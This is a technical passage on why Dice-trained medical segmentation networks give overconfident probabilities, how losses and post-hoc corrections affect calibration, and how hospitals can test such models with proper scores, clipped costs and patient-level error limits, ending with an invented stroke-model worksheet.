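Take the average cross-entropy over N pixels plus w times the soft Dice loss. As before, η is a pixel's true probability and p is its output. D is the soft Dice score of the image, and V is the sum of the outputs plus the expected foreground. One pixel barely changes D or V, so we can treat both as fixed. Raising p changes the cross-entropy part at the rate (p − η)/(N p(1 − p)) and the Dice part at the rate −2w(η − D/2)/V. At the best output these cancel:

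p − η = k p(1 − p)(η − D/2), where k = 2wN/V

The output is too high for pixels with η above D/2 and too low for pixels with η below D/2. The size of the error depends on k, which grows as the foreground becomes rarer because the cross-entropy is averaged over the whole image, whereas the Dice loss depends only on the foreground and the false positives. The table gives the best outputs for w = 1 and D = 0.8, assuming the predicted volume equals the expected volume.

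| True probability | Half the image is foreground | 10% foreground | 1% foreground | Dice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 1 |

With 1% foreground, adding cross-entropy hardly changes the optimum. Lowering the Dice weight to 0.02 would give the same outputs as in the column for half foreground. Summing the cross-entropy over pixels instead of averaging it makes k smaller by a factor of N, so the Dice part has almost no influence on the optimum. Two papers that report training on "Dice plus cross-entropy" may therefore have used very different losses.

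Lux and colleagues compared the losses on four datasets: the INbreast mammograms, 800 retinal photographs, MRI scans of brain metastases and CT scans of kidney tumours. The table gives the largest calibration gap, which is the biggest difference between predicted probability and observed frequency in any group of pixels with similar outputs. The figures for the mammograms and retinal photographs are averages over the best five of 25 runs, and those for the MRI and CT scans come from the best of ten.

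| Dataset | Largest gap, cross-entropy | Largest gap, Dice | Largest gap, sum | Dice score, cross-entropy | Dice score, Dice | Dice score, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 66.2% | 64.9% | 71.8% |
| Retinal vessels | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Brain metastases | not reported | 0.41 | 0.32 | not reported | 69.5% | 73.1% |
| Kidney tumours | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 64.8% | 76.6% | 75.8% |

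Adding cross-entropy to Dice cut the gap by 56% for the vessels but by only 3% to 22% elsewhere. This fits the derivation, since vessels take up a much larger share of retinal photographs than metastases (0.17% of voxels on average) or kidney tumours (0.68%) do of scans. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and for the scans, the researchers trained on patches chosen to contain more foreground than usual.

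The Dice scores for plain cross-entropy may be lower than they need to be, because Lux and colleagues did not report results with a threshold chosen for each image. Choosing the threshold this way removed most of cross-entropy's disadvantage in the TotalSegmentator experiments. We therefore can't tell how much of the 12-point gap on kidney tumours comes from the network and how much from the threshold.

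### Changing the gradient

Under soft Dice, foreground pixels push the predicted foreground probability p up, and background pixels push it down. When the network cannot tell these pixels apart, the pushes balance only at 0 or 1, because both contain the factor p(1 − p). Lux and colleagues replace this factor with the size of the error, which is 1 − p for a foreground pixel and p for a background pixel, and keep the two image-wide factors of the Dice gradient. The upward push then shrinks as p rises while the downward push grows, so they can balance at a value between 0 and 1.

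Lux and colleagues designed this balance to give calibrated outputs. Working it out from their formulas gives a slightly different answer. If a share η of the indistinguishable pixels is foreground, the pushes cancel at

p/(1 − p) = (2 − D)/D × η/(1 − η)

The output odds are the true odds multiplied by (2 − D)/D. With D = 0.8 the multiplier is 1.5, so a true probability of 0.4 becomes 0.5 and 0.6 becomes 0.69. Cross-entropy with a weight of (2 − D)/D on foreground pixels has the same optimum. In both cases, dividing the output odds by the multiplier recovers the true probability if the developer knows D. The masks probably stay good because outputs cross 0.5 where the true probability is D/2, which is close to the best threshold for the Dice score. Summing the outputs will still overestimate volumes.

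The changed update is not the gradient of any loss. For a smooth loss, the effect of pixel A's logit on pixel B's derivative must equal the effect of B's logit on A's derivative, because both are the same second derivative. But if A and B are background pixels with outputs of 0.2 and 0.6, A's logit affects B's derivative twice as strongly under the changed update as B's logit affects A's. Lux and colleagues prove that the two effects are equal only when the two outputs are equal.

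Without a loss, no quantity is certain to decrease when training steps are small enough, so training could in principle circle around a solution. Lux and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because each pixel affects its own derivative far more than it affects those of other pixels, but they leave a proof of stability to future work. Weighted cross-entropy gives the same update, apart from an extra factor that slows it when predictions are near 0 or 1, if the developer recomputes the weights from the image totals at every step and does not differentiate through them.

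On INbreast, the change reduced the expected calibration error of Dice training from 0.0058 to 0.0026 and raised the Dice score from 64.9% to 74.3%. The next table gives the results on all four datasets, with the change applied to Dice alone and to the sum of Dice and cross-entropy.

| Dataset | Largest gap, Dice changed | Largest gap, sum changed | Dice score, Dice changed | Dice score, sum changed |
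|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.15 | 0.16 | 74.3% | 74.4% |
| Retinal vessels | 0.05 | 0.05 | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Brain metastases | 0.14 | 0.15 | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Kidney tumours | 0.13 | 0.14 | 74.0% | 76.8% |

The largest gap fell by about half or more in every comparison. The effect on the masks was less consistent. For kidney tumours, changing Dice alone lowered the Dice score from 76.6% to 74.0%, while changing the sum raised it from 75.8% to 76.8%. Each of these figures comes from a single selected run, so differences of one or two points could be chance. For retinal vessels, the more complicated repair method only matched plain cross-entropy in both calibration and Dice score.

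The repaired networks are also far from calibrated on the pixels that matter most. Nearly all pixels in a mammogram are obvious background, which keeps the average error small. When Lux and colleagues counted only pixels that the annotator or the network had marked as foreground, the repair lowered the calibration error on INbreast from 0.40 to 0.24. That is lower than cross-entropy's 0.32, but an average gap of 24 percentage points is too large for a surgeon to treat the outputs as probabilities. In a test with a transformer network on the kidney scans, the change to the summed loss reduced the largest gap from 0.23 to 0.12 and lowered the Dice score from 67.6% to 66.9%.

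### Squaring the errors

Yeung, Rundo and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating the Dice loss to handle neural network overconfidence*, obtain a similar effect with an ordinary loss. They write the denominator of soft Dice as twice the overlap plus the false positives and the false negatives, and raise each pixel's error to a power γ:

DSC++ loss = 1 − 2 Σ pᵢyᵢ / (2 Σ pᵢyᵢ + Σ [pᵢ(1 − yᵢ)]^γ + Σ [(1 − pᵢ)yᵢ]^γ)

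With γ = 1 this is the soft Dice loss. With γ = 2, an error of 0.9 counts as 0.81 and an error of 0.1 as 0.01, so the loss penalizes an intermediate probability on an uncertain pixel less than a confident wrong prediction.

Expanding the squares for γ = 2 turns the denominator into Σ pᵢ² + Σ yᵢ. The resulting loss is the one V-Net used in 2016, apart from details such as smoothing constants. Developers whose software squares the terms in the denominator therefore already have this repair.

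For averaged labels, setting the derivative to zero gives a best output of η/S, capped at 1, where η is the true probability and S is one minus the loss. With S = 0.8, a true probability of 0.4 becomes 0.5, 0.6 becomes 0.75, and everything above 0.8 becomes 1. For the lung nodule that only one of four experts outlined, the best output was 1 under soft Dice. With this loss, S is 0.5 and the best output is 0.5. That is still twice the true probability of 0.25, so summing the outputs gives twice the expected volume.

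Yeung and colleagues tested the loss on six public datasets, including skin lesions, colon polyps and cell nuclei. They report significantly lower log loss and Brier scores than with soft Dice, and similar gains when they substituted it into four other losses built on Dice. In the comparison by Lux and colleagues, the loss with γ = 2 reduced the largest gap from 0.32 to 0.18 for breast masses, from 0.35 to 0.06 for retinal vessels, from 0.41 to 0.14 for metastases and from 0.35 to 0.15 for kidney tumours. The Dice score dropped only for kidney tumours, by one point.

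These are good results for such a small change to the code, but some confident errors remain. Among kidney-scan voxels that the annotator or the network had marked, the log loss was 6.4 with the exponent, compared with 5.5 for ordinary soft Dice and 1.3 with the changed gradient. Lux and colleagues also point out that the exponent shrinks the gradient for images with many errors, so a network may learn less from difficult scans.

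### Penalising miscalibration directly

A developer can also add calibration error to the loss. Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, sort the voxels of one scan into 20 bins by the model's output. For each bin, they calculate the gap between the average output and the share of voxels that are foreground. They then add the average of these gaps to the Dice and cross-entropy losses as a third, equally weighted term. This is practical in segmentation because a single scan contains enough voxels to fill the bins, whereas a classifier produces only one prediction per image.

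The "hard" version assigns each voxel to one bin, while the "soft" version splits most voxels between two neighbouring bins. The table gives the average calibration error per scan. This measure weights all bins equally, so the figures are much higher than those that weight bins by their number of voxels. The last column averages the Dice scores over the four datasets.

| Training | Heart | Abdominal organs | Brain tumours | Kidneys and tumours | Mean Dice score |
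|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice and cross-entropy | 0.136 | 0.107 | 0.146 | 0.171 | 0.880 |
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.130 | 0.103 | 0.142 | 0.160 | 0.872 |
| Dice and cross-entropy, temperature scaling | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.135 | 0.145 | 0.880 |
| With hard calibration term | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.132 | 0.131 | 0.880 |
| With soft calibration term | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.102 | 0.109 | 0.873 |

The soft term reduced the calibration error by 33% on average but lowered the Dice score by 0.7 percentage points. The hard term reduced the error by 16% and left the Dice score unchanged. Temperature scaling, which fits one number after training, did about as well as the hard term, so a developer with spare validation scans should try it before retraining. Cross-entropy alone was only slightly better calibrated than the sum on this measure, so a loss with the right optimum did not make these networks well calibrated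 on individual scans.

Barfoot and colleagues acknowledge that training on a calibration measure can be expected to improve it. The improvement was limited when they weighted bins by voxel count. On retinal vessels, Lux and colleagues combined Dice with a calibration term of this kind, without cross-entropy. The largest calibration gap fell from 0.35 to 0.06, but the Dice score fell by two points. DSC++ reached the same gap without that drop in Dice score.

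A calibration term cannot replace the other losses, because a network that outputs the foreground share at every voxel has no calibration gap. Barfoot and colleagues also set the term to zero on scans where the structure is absent, so it has no effect on training there. More than half of the kidney scans contained no cyst. When the researchers pooled the voxels of all the kidney scans, networks trained with the soft term had a calibration error of 0.085, against 0.046 with the hard term. The soft term did better when they excluded scans with missing classes. In a screening programme, where most scans are healthy, the term would rarely contribute to training.

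The soft version is also harder to tune. Its Dice score fell as Barfoot and colleagues raised the number of bins or the term's weight. They suggest 10 to 20 bins and a weight below 1 when mask quality matters.

### Correcting a finished network

An early repair was to train several networks from different starting values and average their outputs. *Confidence Calibration and Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Medical Image Segmentation* (2019) reports that averaging five or more Dice-trained networks notably improved calibration on three medical tasks. Averaging separate networks did better than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages repeated predictions from one network while randomly switching off parts of it.

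Averaging the outputs of several networks helps only where the networks disagree. If five networks all reach the soft Dice optimum and the best attainable Dice score is 0.8, each outputs 1 for a pixel with a 0.6 probability of being tumour, and so does their average. Real networks differ most on pixels near the threshold, so those pixels get intermediate values. An average of 0.4 means that two of the five networks marked the pixel, but the probability that it is tumour may be quite different. Five networks also take five times as long to train and run as one.

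Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, which the developer chooses to minimise cross-entropy on validation scans. An output of 0.5 stays at 0.5, which conveniently leaves the mask unchanged but also leaves any error at 0.5 uncorrected. Dice-trained networks tend to have such an error, as their outputs cross 0.5 where the true probability is about D/2. In the example with 1% foreground and D = 0.8, an output of 0.5 from a network trained on the summed loss corresponds to a true probability of 0.40, whatever the temperature. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the rescaled logit, so it can correct this error too.

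*Post Training Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Networks For Medical Image Segmentation* (Rousseau, Becker and colleagues, 2020) compares four methods on the brain tumours of BRATS 2018 and the strokes of ISLES 2018. The methods are Platt scaling, a small extra layer that also uses neighbouring voxels, Monte Carlo dropout, and retraining only the network's final layer with cross-entropy. The table gives the results for networks trained on soft Dice from the start. The dropout row shows the better-calibrated of two versions on each dataset.

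| Correction | Calibration error, BRATS | Dice score, BRATS | Calibration error, ISLES | Dice score, ISLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 1.09% | 0.877 | 2.25% | 0.407 |
| Final layer retrained | 1.03% | 0.876 | 2.19% | 0.491 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.25% | 0.873 | 2.31% | 0.497 |

On BRATS, every method improved calibration without appreciably lowering the Dice score. To the researchers' surprise, the Dice-trained networks were no worse calibrated than those trained on cross-entropy, even before correction. This may be because few pixels in this task are uncertain, in which case soft Dice and cross-entropy have nearly the same optimum.

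On ISLES, where the uncertainty is higher, the Dice-trained networks were clearly worse calibrated than those trained on cross-entropy. All but one of the corrections also lowered the Dice score significantly, and Platt scaling lowered it most. We would expect a successful correction to do this. If a voxel's true probability is 0.35 and the uncorrected output is near 1, the corrected output falls below 0.5 and the voxel drops out of the mask. The simplest solution is to keep the old mask and show the corrected probabilities beside it.

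Rousseau and colleagues found that no method was best throughout and that the spread between patients hardly changed, so a correction that works on average still leaves some patients with overconfident maps and others with underconfident ones. The formula for the summed loss suggests that this is partly because the right correction depends on how much of the image is foreground. With D = 0.8, an output of 0.85 corresponds to a true probability of 0.76 if half the image is foreground, 0.60 if a tenth is, and 0.43 if a hundredth is. A single temperature or Platt correction would change 0.85 to the same value in all three images.

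If users need only volumes, they can correct the volumes without changing the maps. Bertels and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained with either loss overestimated small lesions and underestimated large ones. They fitted a straight line between predicted and true volumes on the training patients and used it to adjust the predicted volumes for other patients. No significant average bias remained, except for the Dice-trained network on brain tumours, where the bias shrank from −3.9 to −2.3 ml. Errors were smaller on training patients than on new ones, so they recommend fitting the line on separate validation patients when enough are available.

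### Whether the ranking survives

If a pixel with a true probability of 0.4 and another with 0.9 both get an output of exactly 1, no rescaling can separate them. With equal numbers of both kinds, the best correction gives them all 0.65. The corrected map is calibrated on average, but a surgeon could not use it to find the doubtful part of the edge.

Real networks stop training before they reach this optimum, so some of the ranking may survive. As an idealised case, suppose each pixel's logit starts at zero and moves independently under gradient descent on soft Dice, while D stays at 0.7. The gradient on each logit is proportional to η − D/2, which is 0.05 for the pixel with η = 0.4 and 0.55 for the pixel with η = 0.9. The second logit rises faster, and when that pixel's output reaches 0.999, the other's is about 0.988. Both look certain on a colour map, but their logits still differ by about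 2.5, which is enough for a correction to use. A real network shares its parameters between pixels, and its Dice score changes during training, so its ranking may be much less orderly.

The evidence from trained networks is mixed. On heart MRI, *On the dice loss gradient and the ways to mimic it* found that accuracy was flat for outputs between 0.1 and 0.8 after Dice training, so a pixel at 0.7 was no more likely to be heart than one at 0.2. On BRATS, however, Platt scaling came within 0.06 percentage points of retraining the final layer. Platt scaling can only stretch and shift the existing logits, whereas a retrained final layer can use many features of each pixel to separate pixels that had identical outputs. The small difference suggests that either the logits still ranked the pixels fairly well or the final layer's features added little information.

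Retraining only the final layer may not be enough, because the earlier layers were also trained with soft Dice. Learning features that distinguish a true probability of 0.5 from 0.9 does little to reduce that loss if both are above the threshold. If those features are missing, the developer must retrain more of the network.

Storing only a network's output probabilities can destroy a ranking that training has left intact. On the retinal photographs, Lux and colleagues found that in vessel pixels, the foreground logit of their Dice-trained networks averaged 26 and the background logit −29. The softmax output depends on the difference between the two, and once that difference exceeds about 17, 32-bit numbers round the output to exactly 1. Developers who plan to correct a network later should therefore save the logits, not just the probabilities. With the changed gradient, the average logits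 were 3.7 and −1.9, a difference well below that limit.

### Scans from another hospital

A correction is based on how often pixels with a given output turned out to be foreground on one set of scans. Suppose that 80% of pixels with an output of 0.99 were tumour at the hospital where the developer fitted the correction. The corrected map then shows 0.8 for those pixels. If another hospital's scanner produces an artefact that the network also scores at 0.99, and only 40% of pixels with that output are tumour there, the map will still show 0.8. Lux and colleagues give this weakness as a reason to repair the training instead.

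Repairing the training may not solve the problem either. A network trained with a better loss can still be confidently wrong about an artefact it has never seen, and the published comparisons give little evidence of how often this happens. Yeung, Lux, Barfoot, Rousseau and their colleagues all tested their networks on images from the same collections they had trained on. Barfoot and colleagues list testing across datasets as future work.

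Until such tests exist, it is safest to assume that each new hospital needs its own check and perhaps its own correction. Temperature and Platt scaling suit this because they fit only one or two numbers and need far fewer annotated scans than retraining. The scans should come from many patients, because thousands of pixels from one patient mostly repeat the same error.

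## Testing a trained model before relying on it

A network trained on soft Dice can have a high Dice score on test scans and still give wrong probabilities and volumes. A hospital should therefore test every output its doctors will use, on patients whose scans were not used to train, tune or correct the network. Before the test, it should also write down the results it requires, because once the results are in, it is easy to pick out a figure that makes the network look good.

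### Scoring the target on all cases

The right score depends on what the hospital needs from the model.

| Target | Score | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Brier score or log loss | Giving every case the average frequency |
| Mask | Dice score for each lesion, distance between outlines | A second annotator |
| Volume | Mean error and mean absolute error | Giving every patient the average volume |
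| Decision | Total cost of misses and false alarms | Treating everyone, treating no one |

A raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give the example of a model with a Brier score of 0.10 for a condition that 20% of patients have. Predicting 0.2 for every patient, which requires knowing only the prevalence, scores 0.16, so the model reduces the loss by 37.5%.

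The test must include patients without the disease, because scoring only those who turned out to have it favours models that exaggerate the risk (the forecaster's dilemma). Routine hospital data often have a similar gap. If doctors order a follow-up scan only for patients whom the model flags, nobody discovers the cases it misses, so the hospital also has to follow up a random sample of unflagged patients.

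### Calibration by class and near the threshold

Suppose 1% of the pixels in a set of scans are tumour, and a network outputs 0.7 for every tumour pixel and 0 for every other pixel. All the pixels at 0.7 are tumour, so the calibration gap in that group is 0.3. The usual calibration error weights each group by its number of pixels, which gives 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. This looks excellent, even though the network's output is off by 0.3 on every tumour pixel.

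The tester should therefore check each class's output separately and list the gap for each group of outputs as well as the average. As Tichy recommends, the tester should select pixels by their output, for example all those above 0.01, and not by their annotation. The pixels below 0.01 need a separate check for missed lesions. If 2,000 of a million such pixels are tumour, the gap is only about 0.002, even though those pixels could be one patient's entire tumour.

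When a model is used to make decisions, its calibration matters mainly near the decision threshold, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out. If the threshold is 0.2, patients with outputs just above it should have risks above 0.2, and those with outputs just below it should have risks below 0.2. An average over all flagged patients cannot confirm this. For example, 40% of flagged patients might have the disease, but only 10% of those with outputs between 0.2 and 0.3, who should therefore not have been flagged.

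A disappointing probability score can mean that the model is miscalibrated or that it can't tell the cases apart. Flores and colleagues separate the two by fitting the best increasing correction to the test outputs. The amount by which this lowers the score is the calibration loss, and recalibration can remove much of it. Reducing the rest requires a better model or better data. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) extends this division to predictions other than classes. On a small test set, the correction also fits chance variation, which makes the calibration loss look larger than it is.

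### Scoring over a range of costs

A hospital often knows only roughly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Proper losses can deal with this because they are mixtures of threshold losses, so each one averages the cost of decisions at different thresholds. For a smooth loss with no penalty for a certain and correct forecast,

loss(q, y) = ∫₀¹ ω(t) Lₜ(q, y) dt

where Lₜ is the threshold loss at t, which is 1 − t for a miss and t for a false alarm, and ω is the function that links the slopes of the two loss components. Flores and colleagues trace the formula to Shuford and colleagues in 1966, and credit Schervish (1989) with recognising it as an average over decisions with different costs.

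For the Brier score, the weight ω(t) is 2 at every threshold t. A positive case with a forecast of 0.7 has a loss only at thresholds above 0.7, and integrating 2(1 − t) from 0.7 to 1 gives 0.09, which is (1 − 0.7)². For the log loss, ω(t) is 1/(t(1 − t)), which puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

Neither set of weights is likely to match how bad each kind of error is for the hospital. If a miss is between 4 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold lies between 0.05 and 0.20. The Brier score puts only 15% of its weight in that range, and the log loss puts less weight there than on thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01.

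Flores and colleagues therefore average only over a plausible range from a to b. They replace every output below a with a and every output above b with b, an operation called clipping, and do the same to the labels. With thresholds spread evenly over the range, the average cost is

[(y − clip(q))² − (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a))

Their theorem as printed omits the factor of 2, though their proof includes it. The omission doesn't affect the ranking of models. In the log version, which spreads thresholds evenly in log odds, the printed formula has the wrong sign. The table gives the average cost for single cases when a = 0.05 and b = 0.20.

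| Output | Brier score, positive | Clipped cost, positive | Brier score, negative | Clipped cost, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.875 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.567 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.125 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.125 |

The clipped cost is the same for outputs of 0.30 and 0.90, because every threshold in the range leads to the same decision for both. It is therefore proper but not strictly proper. It is also a poor training loss on its own. A positive case with an output of 0.01 has the highest possible cost, but raising the output slightly does not change the cost, so the gradient is zero.

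Flores and colleagues apply the score to predictions of breast cancer risk. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, depending on the guideline. The table compares a logistic regression with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. For the second version, the researchers set an internal decision threshold of 2%. The last two columns use the range from 1.66% to 3% without dividing by its width.

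| Model | AUC | Brier score | Log loss | Clipped Brier | Clipped log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

The modified XGBoost is clearly the worst on the ordinary Brier score and log loss, but the best over the range that doctors would use. The researchers do not compare the models with treating everyone. By the formula, treating every woman would give a clipped Brier score of at most 0.000624, whatever the prevalence. The first two models therefore did worse in this range than treating every woman, which requires no model.

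The range of thresholds should come from doctors and patients, who can judge which may be too low or too high. The score also assumes that treatment has the same drawbacks whether or not the patient is ill.

Such evaluation is rare. Flores and colleagues used a language model to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness) and CHIL (health). Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. At CHIL, 78.8% reported the AUC, which ignores calibration. Fewer than 15% of the papers used proper scores, and at ICML fewer than 5% did. The percentages are approximate because the researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand, but a few misread papers could not explain such a strong preference for accuracy and AUC.

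### When the software hides its probabilities

Some software only reports whether a case is above a threshold. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the user can change the threshold, one query per patient is enough to estimate a proper score. For each patient, the tester draws a random threshold t between 0 and 1 and checks whether the hidden output exceeds it. To estimate the Brier score, the tester assigns a penalty of twice the threshold loss at t. The average of this penalty over random thresholds is exactly the Brier score.

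The random thresholds add noise. For the Brier score, the extra variance is at most 1/3 per patient, so with 1,000 patients it contributes a standard error of up to 0.018, which can exceed the gap between models that score 0.10 and 0.11. For the log loss, the extra variance for a positive case with output q is 1/q − 1 − (log q)², which is 0.5 at q = 0.5 but 78 at q = 0.01. Plaud and colleagues recommend drawing more thresholds near 0 and 1 for the log loss. The Brier score is safer for a saturated Dice-trained network, which may make many confident errors. A tester who knows the range of plausible costs can also estimate the clipped cost directly by drawing thresholds only from that range and averaging the threshold losses.

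Plaud and colleagues tried the method on four open language models answering yes/no questions. Adding a constant to the logit of one answer has the same effect as moving the threshold. With one query for each of 1,024 questions, they fitted a temperature that gave over 98% of the improvement possible with full access to the probabilities. Reconstructing the probabilities by repeated queries took five or six per question to match that result. Their method for estimating calibration error needs far more data than the usual one, and all the methods are limited to two classes.

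### Ranking right decisions above wrong ones

With three or more classes, a wrong decision can get a better Brier score than a right one. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and the first class is correct. Choosing the most probable class is right, and the Brier score summed over classes is 0.653. If the model instead gives 0.51, 0.49 and 0, and the second class is correct, the choice is wrong but the score is 0.520, which is better because it is lower.

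Adding a fixed penalty for wrong choices can prevent this. Ahmadian (2026) works out how large the penalty must be in *Minimal Superior Penalties*. With c classes, a correct choice can have a Brier score of up to (c − 1)/c, and a wrong one can have a score as close to 1/2 as desired. Any penalty above the difference is enough. The difference is zero for two classes and about 0.167 for three, where an earlier proposal used a penalty of 0.667.

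The penalised score stays strictly proper only if a fixed rule picks one class when several tie for the highest probability. If every tied class counts as correct, a forecast that gives all classes equal probability never incurs the penalty. When the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this uniform forecast gets a better expected score than the true probabilities once the penalty exceeds 0.093.

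A larger penalty also makes the score behave more like a count of errors and less like a measure of probabilities. Ahmadian tested whether a larger penalty helps in choosing which stage of a network's training to keep. The larger, earlier penalty gave a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) only 0.0036 higher than a penalty just above the minimum, and the 95% interval included zero. These scores are also based on the rule of choosing the most probable class, which is the wrong rule when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. For medical use, it is clearer to report a proper score alongside the total of the decision errors, weighted by severity.

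### Healthy, uncertain and unfamiliar cases

The tester should report results on scans without a lesion separately, because the Dice score on them is either undefined or depends on how the software treats empty masks. These results should include the share of healthy patients with a false alarm and the average volume marked in them. If 1% of patients have a lesion, a false-alarm rate of 5% means about five false alarms for every patient with a lesion. The healthy group should include patients with harmless findings that look like lesions.

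Testing on uncertain cases shows whether the model is saturated. If several experts have outlined the same scans, the tester can compare the model's output for each pixel with the share of experts who marked it. An output near 1 where one expert in four saw a nodule is the kind of error expected at the optimum of the soft Dice loss, and tests on clear cases alone will miss it.

Each hospital also needs a separate result. If a model misses 1% of lesions at nine of ten equally large hospitals and 20% at the tenth, its overall miss rate is 2.9%.

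A tester can reuse existing test data when only the prevalence changes. Suppose half the test patients have the disease but only 5% will have it in practice. The tester corrects the model's probabilities for the new prevalence, counts each positive patient 0.1 times and each negative one 1.9 times, and scores the resulting decisions. If the future prevalence is uncertain, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* averages the benefit of the decisions over a range of prevalences, keeping the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms fixed. The average spreads its weight evenly over the log odds of prevalence, so for a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight lies on each side of 1 in 1,000. A clipped log score gives this average without a separate calculation for each prevalence.

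The paper applies the same ideas to predictions of death in intensive care. The model had a higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients, but it was badly miscalibrated for them and less accurate at every prevalence examined. According to the paper, the sample is too small to generalise from, since about 10% of patients were African American and about 10% of all patients died.

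Reweighting can't replace a test at another hospital, where different scanners or milder cases may change the images themselves.

### Counting patients instead of pixels

If a model misses a share m of positive patients, the chance that it misses none in a random sample of n positive patients is (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 0.049, so a test with no misses in 300 positive patients supports a miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after a test with no misses is about 3/n.

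| Positive patients tested | Limit with no misses | Limit with two misses |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.21% |

If 1% of patients have the disease, finding 300 who have it takes about 30,000 patients. A hospital can include extra positive patients to save time, but these patients should be representative of everyone with the disease, not just the most obvious cases.

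Having many pixels does not make up for having few patients. A network that fails to recognise a lesion usually misses most of its pixels at once, so the pixels are not independent. If 300 lesions contain 1,000 pixels each, treating the pixels as independent would give a limit of 0.001% instead of 1%. Confidence intervals for Dice scores, volumes and calibration have the same problem, so the tester should calculate them by repeatedly resampling whole patients, and hospitals too when the results are meant to apply to new hospitals.

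Treating related results as independent can change a conclusion, as it does in Ahmadian's experiment. A test that treats the 90 pairs of results for each score as independent gives p = 0.017. But the pairs come from repeated training runs, each used twice, in only nine combinations of dataset and difficulty. Ahmadian had planned eight of these combinations in advance. Averaging the results within each of the eight gives p = 0.50 for the Brier score and p = 0.125 for the log loss. Even those eight combinations are variations on just two datasets.

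Checking calibration near a low threshold also takes many patients. If ten patients in a group of 1,000 turn out to have the disease, the true risk could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

### A worksheet for an invented stroke model

This example is invented. A network trained on Dice and cross-entropy outlines stroke lesions on CT and gives each patient a probability of having one. Doctors want to use it to alert the stroke team and to estimate lesion volume. They consider a miss 9 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the probability threshold for an alert lies between 0.05 and 0.10. The test covers 2,000 consecutive patients at three hospitals. All had a follow-up MRI, which showed a lesion in 300 of them.

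| Check | Required in advance | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per patient, thresholds 0.05 to 0.10 | Below 0.064 (alerting for everyone) and 0.139 (for no one) | 0.015 | Yes |
| Patients with outputs from 0.05 to 0.10 | Lesion rate between 5% and 10% | 10 of 143, or 7% | Yes |
| Calibration error, all voxels pooled | None, recorded only | 0.004 | – |
| Voxels with outputs above 0.5 | Gap below 0.10 | Average output 0.94, lesion in 62% | No |
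| Lesion volume, mean absolute error | At most 10 ml | 16 ml | No |
| False alarms without a lesion, threshold 0.05 | At most 25% | 400 of 1,700, or 24% | Yes |
| 80 patients on whom radiologists disagreed | Average output within 0.10 of lesion rate | Average output 0.71, lesion in 43% | No |
| Average cost if prevalence falls to 5% | Below 0.046 (alerting for no one) | 0.011 | Yes |
| Misses overall, threshold 0.05 | 95% limit at most 3% | 2 of 300, limit 2.1% | Yes |
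| Misses at hospital A | 95% limit at most 5% | 0 of 130, limit 2.3% | Yes |
| Misses at hospital B | 95% limit at most 5% | 0 of 110, limit 2.7% | Yes |
| Misses at hospital C | 95% limit at most 5% | 2 of 60, limit 10% | No |

Hospitals A and B can use the alerts at a threshold of 0.05. The model is overconfident about patients on whom radiologists disagreed, but their risk of 43% is far above the threshold, so alerts for them are still right on average. Hospital C should wait because it would need about 65 more patients with a lesion to meet the limit, even if the model misses none of their lesions.

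Hospitals should not show the voxel map as probabilities, because voxels displayed at 94% are lesion only 62% of the time. A reader could not detect this from the pooled error of 0.004. The developer can try one of the repairs for overconfidence and fit a correction for the volumes, using data from patients outside this test. The developer then needs to test both outputs again on new patients.
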